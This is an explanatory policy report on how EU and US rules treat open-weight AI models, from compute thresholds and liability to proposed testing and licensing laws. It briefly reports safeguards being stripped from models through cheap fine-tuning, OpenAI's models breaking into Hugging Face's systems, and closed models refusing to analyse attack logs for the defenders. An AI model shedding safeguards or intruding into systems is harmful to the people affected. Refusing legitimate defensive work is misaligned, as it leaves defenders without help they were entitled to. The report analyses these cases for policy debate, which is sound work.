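DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time and stayed below every compute threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts its training text at 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

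6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's. The hardware figures fit this estimate. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, so each chip would have performed about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for that chip.

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on multilingual, coding and maths tests with an eleventh of the active parameters. Yet the EU presumes systemic risk in the lower-scoring Llama model, which passed the EU's threshold after about 4 trillion of its more than 15 trillion training tokens.

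Developers have since trained larger open models on more text, and several now reach the EU's threshold. The DeepSeek and Moonshot figures below come from *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU threshold (10^25) | California and New York (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
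| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Too close to call | Below |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 49 billion | Unknown | At least 1 to 2 × 10^25, from the hardware | Probably above | Probably below |
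| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 55 billion | Unknown | 1.3 × 10^25 if 40 trillion tokens | Probably above | Probably below |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | Unknown | 2.1 × 10^25 if 33 trillion tokens | Probably above | Probably below |

Kimi K3 would pass the EU's training-compute threshold after 16 trillion tokens. That is only slightly more than Moonshot used to train the much smaller K2, so K3 is probably over the threshold. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is even more likely to be over because it had additional post-training.

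DeepSeek-V4-Pro is hard to classify. Its main training run ended 3% below the systemic-risk threshold, and post-training counts towards the total. But *DeepSeek-V4* describes an unusual kind of post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as maths and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. The European Commission doesn't count the training of a teacher model, so DeepSeek could argue that training the specialists doesn't count. The Commission also accepts a 30% margin of error, so an honest estimate could fall on either side of the threshold. DeepSeek therefore has either all the systemic-risk duties or, with a suitable licence, very few, depending on a small difference in the count.

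None of these models comes near 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. The leading closed models are probably much larger. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* guesses that Claude Mythos 5 uses 1.3 trillion parameters for each token, and a model of that size would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 13 trillion training tokens. The guess could be well off, but it suggests how California's law could cover the best closed models and none of the open ones, even though it doesn't mention how developers release their models.

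The EU's threshold and the one in Biden's revoked order also attach no duties to the computing power used to run a model, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out. Yet a model often does better on hard problems when it can spend longer on them. The developer of a hosted model can limit how long it works on a request, but anyone with enough chips can run a downloaded copy for as long as they like.

Lawmakers set the thresholds high partly to spare smaller developers. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. It may be harder to show that ESM3 is general-purpose at all, because the Commission's guidelines use the ability to produce language, images or video as a criterion,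 which DeepSeek-V3 would easily meet. California has no power to designate models, so a model trained with less compute than its threshold stays outside its law, however capable the model is.

### Copies that someone else has modified

Further training can remove a model's safeguards as well as add skills. The result may be a model that nobody has assessed, and the person who modified it usually has no duty to assess it.

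Under the EU's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is training compute greater than a third of what the original model took. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose somebody trains the model on another 100 million tokens, about the length of several hundred novels. That takes

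6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

which is about 50,000 times too little to make them a provider. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original compute, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, the guidelines supply fallback figures. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP, some 150,000 times more than this example.

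Much larger projects can also stay below the one-third line. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model made by retraining an existing one, and counts the compute by a method from the guidelines. The larger version took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 88,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. That is 20,000 times the compute in the example, but less than half of what a modifier of DeepSeek-V3 would need to become a provider. The developers note that their total is well below 10^25 FLOP, so the systemic-risk duties don't apply. They would count as a provider only if the original model took less than about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put them over the one-third line.

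The European Commission deliberately set this threshold high. Its FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then need to document only their own changes. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* explained that many European businesses adapt existing models instead of building their own, and that small changes shouldn't bring all of a provider's obligations. This is sensible for a firm training a model on its product catalogue.

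A modification that uses little compute can still make a model much more dangerous. Because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat such a modification as a new model, but it has given developers little reason to expect that. A day after Ergo's release, people posted versions with its safeguards bypassed. They probably had no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

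The same legal gap exists for closed models. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and those customers also use far less than one third of the compute used to train the original model. But the developer can screen the customer's training data, test the fine-tuned model and switch it off.

### Incidents the developer never sees

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and the marketplace OpenRouter was soon offering the model from seven providers (Willison, 2026). Suppose a clinic in Lyon uses K3 through one of these providers, and the model corrupts patient records during a long task. The clinic can see the damage and the provider may have the prompts, but Moonshot has no record of either. If the clinic runs its own copy, there is no outside provider that might have the prompts.

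The deadline for an incident report depends on what the developer knows, so Moonshot wouldn't break the EU's rules by failing to report an incident it didn't know about. Those rules also don't require the clinic or the host to tell Moonshot. Health or cybersecurity law might require the clinic to report the disruption, but the report might not identify the model, and it would probably go to a different authority.

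This also makes incident reports hard to compare. A developer that hosts its model can search its logs for incidents, but an open-weight developer may have no logs to search. A hosted model with ten reports may therefore be safer than an open-weight model with none, and a regulator that compared only the counts would favor the developer with less information about incidents.

This gap follows from the privacy that many users want, not from lawmakers favouring open models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), people can run an open-weight model on trusted domestic infrastructure without sending prompts to the original developer, which complicates rules aimed at providers. The developer could see more if every copy sent records back, but hospitals and banks would then lose a main reason for downloading the weights, and a criminal would disable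 the reporting. Closed developers have a milder version of the problem. Some promise business customers not to keep their data, and even a developer with full logs can miss an attack that a customer has split into harmless-looking requests.

### Model libraries and hosts

The company hosting the clinic's model and the library that stores the weights are both easier to find than most users, and both could help authorities limit the spread of a dangerous model. Neither has a general duty to do so under the EU's rules for general-purpose models or the frontier laws of California and New York, which bind the developer. China goes further by requiring hosts, too, to complete its filing for public chatbots, but the filing is mostly about what the chatbot writes.

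Outside hosts can matter as much as the developer's own service. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once its weights were released. The expert called this an amplifying effect, since the developer gains computing capacity that other companies have paid for. Those companies can also keep offering the model after its developer stops.

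*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) gives some idea of how visible the EU's rules are on Hugging Face, a library that doesn't enforce them. The researchers collected public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. These included about 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces", which are mostly demonstration apps. The researchers searched the repositories' descriptions (cards), discussions and change notes for the AI Act's name, number and abbreviation. Two people classified the matches separately and settled their disagreements together.

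They had to throw out more than half of the matches. Many came from the search term "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. What remained was very little:

| Where they looked | Total searched | Genuine mentions of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Repository cards | More than 4 million | 1,394 |
| Discussions | More than 1 million | 41 |
| Change notes | About 73 million | 132 |

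Of the 1,394 cards, 1,012 were for models. Nearly all of these contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, in some cases just that users were responsible for complying. One developer claimed that its model wasn't general-purpose because it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, but that figure is an indicative one from the Commission's guidelines and isn't in the Act.

These counts are weak evidence that developers are breaking the law. Most repositories hold small or specialised models that carry no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and a developer can publish a training summary without naming the Act. The study also left out mentions in other languages. Posting a model on Hugging Face isn't enough to qualify for the open-source exemption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers rely on the exemption without meeting its conditions,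 but they didn't test how many do.

The discussions show how little the library's users can do to police each other. Users alleged a breach of the Act in 15 of the 41 threads, but one person started ten of those 15. Other users reported that person as spam in three threads, and repository owners hid two. The Act did affect at least one well-known release. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, told users they had retired the models partly to prepare for the Act's requirements.

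There are fair reasons not to hold model libraries responsible for every model they host. A library with 3 million models can't test each one the way the EU expects a developer to test a frontier model, and it knows less than the developer about how each was made. If it had to approve every upload, it might accept uploads only from large companies. These reasons are weaker for a business that runs a few powerful models for paying customers, because it can monitor use much as a closed developer does.

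Closed models mostly avoid this gap. A cloud company runs a closed model under a contract, and the developer keeps its own legal duties and can require the company to stop running it.

### Developers that are hard to reach

Being Chinese doesn't exempt Moonshot from the EU AI Act, but a legal duty is worth less if nobody can enforce it. When K3 came out, Mowshowitz presumed that Moonshot wouldn't comply with EU or Californian law, and that neither the EU nor California would act for the time being. California's law may not apply, because K3 is probably below the state's compute threshold. The prediction matters more for the EU, because K3 is probably above the EU's threshold and the AI Office has since begun enforcement. Outsiders can't tell whether the prediction has held, because they don't know which developers the Office has questioned.

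张 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI法案强制执行 中国大模型企业集体缺席透明度准则签署* that about 190 organisations had signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content by early August 2026, but no Chinese developer of large models had. The code is voluntary, so not signing it was not in itself a breach of the law.

If the Commission took a model off the EU market, a Chinese company that sells hosted access could lose all its European customers, but a company that only publishes weights might lose little. The Commission also has to choose which cases to pursue. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

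If a developer's licence excludes the EU, a European company that builds the model into a product anyway becomes the provider. That company then has to document how the developer trained the model, which it may have no way of finding out.

California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up can raise enough money to train a frontier model long before it earns that much. The American company Thinking Machines, for instance, released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. If a company below the revenue threshold trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, California would require it to provide a basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a safety framework or a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

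Lawmakers chose the revenue threshold to protect young companies, and it applies equally to open-weight and closed developers. A closed developer that later crosses the threshold still controls its model when the heavier duties begin, but an open-weight developer may cross it after releasing the weights, when a new framework can do little about copies people already have.

### Compensation for people who are harmed

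Liability law could fill some of these gaps, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it even if no regulator oversees it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends the EU's rules on defective products to software, and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

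Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both came out before that date, so copies people have already downloaded probably fall under the old 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

The new directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". The exemption is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research, according to the recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* lists the exemption among the changes that lawmakers agreed in December 2023.

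The exemption covers only open-source software supplied non-commercially. A university that publishes a model for research could qualify, but Moonshot probably couldn't with K3. Its licence requires companies that sell access to models to get a separate agreement once their group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, and Willison credits Moonshot with calling the model "open weight" instead of open source. Moonshot also sells hosted access, and under the directive a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024).

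Closed models don't get this exemption. The recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, treat software as a product whether people install it or use it as a hosted service, but they exclude information, including "mere source code". An open-weight developer might argue that weights are information in this sense. That argument seems weak, since people download weights to run them, but the directive doesn't mention weights.

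Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer, however little compute the modification used. Unless product-safety law sets its own test, a change is substantial if the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee it and it alters what the product does and makes it more dangerous. A company that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on 100 million tokens and sold the result could therefore be liable as a manufacturer while having no duties as a provider under the AI Act. A volunteer who posted the same model for free would have neither that liability nor those duties.

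The original developer may also be liable for harm caused by a modified model. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and a licence such as Apache 2.0 lets anyone modify the model. An injured person could therefore argue that the developer consented to the change and remains liable for the result. The developer would answer that giving strangers general permission isn't control in any normal sense, and that consent should mean approving a particular change. The developer's reading seems more natural, but courts haven't yet had the chance to decide. Amazon has a further defence for Ergo, because Ergo's licence forbids users to bypass the safeguards.

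Even if a claim succeeds, the directive compensates individuals only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. If an attacker used a model to shut down a factory, the factory's owner would need to rely on some other law, whether the model was open or closed.

An individual may also struggle to find someone to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, but an open-weight developer may have neither. The AI Act doesn't require a representative for an open-source model below the systemic-risk threshold. In some cases, the directive lets a claimant sue an online platform that fails to identify a responsible business in the EU within a month. That rule applies to platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, and it isn't clear that downloading free weights from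 Hugging Face counts as making such a contract.

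## Should open-weight releases carry lighter, equal or heavier duties?

Lawmakers could close many of the gaps around open-weight releases, but people disagree about whether they should. Much of the dispute is about what to do while nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Some would let developers publish until there is evidence of harm. Others want the government to require tests of every capable model before release, and still others want developers to keep the weights private until they can show that publishing is safe.

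### What the industry letter asks for

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". More than 270 organisations had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the campaign was prompted by the debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models.

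The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

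Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from any model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign. But OpenAI and Google, which also sell mostly closed models, did sign.

The letter is mainly an argument against prohibition. It doesn't discuss whether developers should have to assess models, notify an authority or report incidents, so a company can sign it and still support those duties. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed both the letter and the EU's Code of Practice.

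A better argument for lighter duties is Slater's principle that duties should reflect what a developer knows and controls. It makes little sense to require Amazon to monitor copies of Ergo it can't see. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has drafted a statute that would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. Under that definition, the people who stripped Ergo's safeguards would be the developers of the stripped versions. This seems fair to Amazon, but some of those people may be anonymous, and few could assess a frontier model.

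The principle also supports strong duties before release. Before publishing the weights, a developer has full control of the model and knows more about it than anyone else. Carmakers can't control how people drive, but they still have to crash-test their cars. If the government waits for demonstrated harm before it acts, nobody will be able to withdraw the weights that caused it.

### Testing every capable model

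Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in a statement published by the company. He opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The reasoning is that danger depends on what a model can do, so a model that can't help anyone make a virus poses no such risk however its developer releases it. Amodei thinks testing should settle whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. Mishcon de Reya similarly recommends basing regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

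Equal treatment could mean the same test or the same acceptable level of risk. If every developer tests the model it plans to release, an open-weight developer gets credit for refusals that users can remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. If every developer must meet the same risk limit, an open-weight developer has to pass with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, while a closed developer can count the filters on its servers.

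The second version fits Amodei's reasoning better. The duty will often feel heavier to open-weight developers because they have fewer ways to reduce the risk.

Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Exempting less capable models would help most small developers, though not one that trains a frontier model on a small budget. A bigger difficulty is that testing would have to be global to be effective, as Amodei concedes. He hopes China will cooperate at least on biological weapons, since preventing them is in its interest too. But China's proposed export rules don't require safety tests, so an American testing law could leave the strongest open-weight developer free to publish untested models.

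### Proof before publication

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system that puts the burden of proof on developers, who could publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds and testing methods. A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that uses test results to support specific claims about a model.

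Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded the risk threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could limit downloads to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

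The main argument for heavier duties on open-weight releases is that publication is irreversible. Suppose a developer learns a month after release that its model gives attackers serious help, and that the model would stay useful to them for two years after release. The developer can switch off a closed model at that point, but attackers can keep using public weights for the full two years. A testing mistake therefore does much more harm in an open-weight release, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence beforehand.

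Withholding one model does less good if other developers keep publishing theirs. If a rival not covered by the rules publishes an equally capable model four months later, withholding delays attackers by only four months instead of 24. Heavier duties achieve much more if they bind every developer near the frontier, or if the model is far ahead of existing open ones.

The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model suggests that restricted downloads may be the weakest part of the proposal. A sandbox avoids this problem because the developer keeps the weights, but that makes it a form of hosted access.

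The standard of proof is also hard to set. A developer can't prove that a model is safe in every use, only that skilled testers with a certain budget failed to make it dangerous. If regulators asked for more, they would in effect ban open releases of capable models. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show what a demanding but achievable standard could look like, though that model was less capable than the best closed ones.

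Better safeguards would make the standard easier to meet. Özcan and colleagues describe research on models that resist tampering, weights that only someone with a key can modify, and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. All are at an early stage. According to Gomes, AISI found that people could still remove protections in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

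### Does restriction defeat itself?

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk elsewhere, because people would turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules, where their activity would be less visible to authorities.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a ban on weights or shows that evasion outweighed the restrictions' benefits. For example, more chips might have got through without the controls.

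The concern about foreign models is more convincing. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights, many users would download Chinese models instead and could end up with weaker safeguards. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese developers as the global default for open weights and cites independent testing that found their models far easier to jailbreak than American ones.

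That is a good reason not to ban only American releases, but a much weaker reason not to test them, because American developers could still publish models that passed. However, slow or expensive testing could push users towards Chinese models.

Gomes also acknowledges that if governments subsidised access to monitored cloud services, more users would stay where someone could audit them, though people determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

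The signatories of the July letter add that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. The best evidence is Hugging Face's response after OpenAI's models broke into its systems that month. Axios reports that Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but the models refused on security grounds. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead.

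In the Hugging Face case, open weights helped the victim of an attack. But those models were already public, so a rule for future releases wouldn't have taken them away. Closed developers could also give vetted defenders access to models that refuse less, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. That helps less when a company that hasn't been vetted discovers an attack at night. Defenders probably need some capable open models, but this case doesn't show that they need every new model as soon as it is ready.

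### How much time a few months buys

Supporters of delay can point to AISI's view that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. The argument is fairly good for hacking, because a software company can use an advanced model to find a flaw and send out a fix before attackers get a similar model.

How well this works depends on how quickly people install the fix. Phones and browsers usually update themselves within days or weeks, but a hospital may run old equipment for years without a security update. Defenders also need access to the closed model during the lag, and it has to do the work rather than refuse, which didn't happen for Hugging Face.

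Defences against biological threats are much harder to build. Anthropic warns in its statement that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most people took much longer. Even eleven months is longer than the usual estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

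A short delay could therefore be a reasonable duty for a model whose main danger is hacking, but it would do little to reduce the risk from a model that could help cause a pandemic. The developer of that model would need to remove the dangerous ability in a way users couldn't easily reverse, or keep the weights private.

### Licensing and the First Amendment

A US law that required developers to get permission before publishing weights could conflict with the First Amendment. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, where the government blocks publication in advance.

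Lawyers disagree about whether weights count as speech. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay on the legal affairs site Lawfare, argues that limits on sharing weights target what the weights do, and that the weights themselves generally express nothing. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly drawn.

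Both sides can cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to share an encryption program. The State Department refused permission under export rules, and Bernstein sued. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that the program's source code was speech. Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech because people can't read them as they read source code, though developers could argue that researchers learn from studying them.

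*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still considers restrictions on open releases a form of prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech.

Such protections might resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly and, to stop a film, go to court and prove that the First Amendment didn't protect it. The judge also had to rule promptly. A similar law for model weights could give officials a fixed period to test a model, then require them to approve its release or ask a judge to block it.

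This conflicts with the proposal by Özcan and colleagues that developers prove safety, because it would require the government to prove danger. A law could combine parts of both by requiring the developer to supply test results and access to the model, and requiring officials to justify a refusal in court. Secret criteria like those in the White House's August framework would fit poorly with such a law, because a developer can't easily challenge a standard it hasn't seen.

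### A ban or a bargain

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on).

The government could enforce a ban on open-weight models fairly well against American developers, large cloud companies and Hugging Face, all of which US courts can reach. It would have much more trouble enforcing one against existing copies. Some US officials were reportedly considering a narrower ban, on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei objects that this ban would do nothing to stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

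Sovereignty is a serious concern for countries with little computing power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the specialised chips that AI needs. Organisations in other countries can adapt a small downloaded model to run on an ordinary server, but without such a model they would have to send their data to a foreign provider. A ban limited to the most capable models would avoid much of this problem, because few of these organisations could run such models anyway.

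The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wants more open releases. Leading AI companies are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats without the risk of breaking competition law. The institute proposes that, in return, the companies should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

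The proposal would give American users a steadier alternative to Chinese models and add an outside check before release. But a company that prefers to keep its models closed would have little reason to help a model pass the check, since failing would postpone the release. The evaluators would therefore need to guard against developers who exaggerate a model's danger as well as those who understate it. The proposal also depends on companies wanting the safe harbour, so it wouldn't affect Moonshot or an American developer that didn't need it.

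### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that could change the duties for open-weight releases, but none had passed by early December 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override state AI laws.

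Three newer proposals share a broad design, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table below assumes that each proposal treats publishing weights as a release.

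| Proposal | Main provisions | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill | Power to shut down or restrict risky models | Could stop official downloads and hosting, but not private copies |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Blocking would work only before publication |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent checks, but no binding federal safety standards | Government could act on a bad result before publication |
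| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Officials could refuse a licence, but revoking one later would achieve little |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing before internal or external use, binding standards and developer liability | Officials would see the model while its weights were still private |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text would require large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, much as California does, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Officials could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which could leave more open-weight models outside it because most take less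 compute to train than the leading closed ones.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest to the position of Özcan and colleagues. It would also be the most exposed to a prior restraint challenge if courts decided that weights were speech.

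Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For open weights, liability would depend largely on whether a model still counted as the developer's after someone else had retrained it. If it did, the risk of lawsuits might discourage companies from publishing weights even when officials had no objection.

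Other members of Congress want to encourage open releases. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Congress could enact this alongside a testing law, since the models it promoted would then have passed the tests.

The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would not apply until mid-2028, about a year after weights as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 are likely to be free to download.
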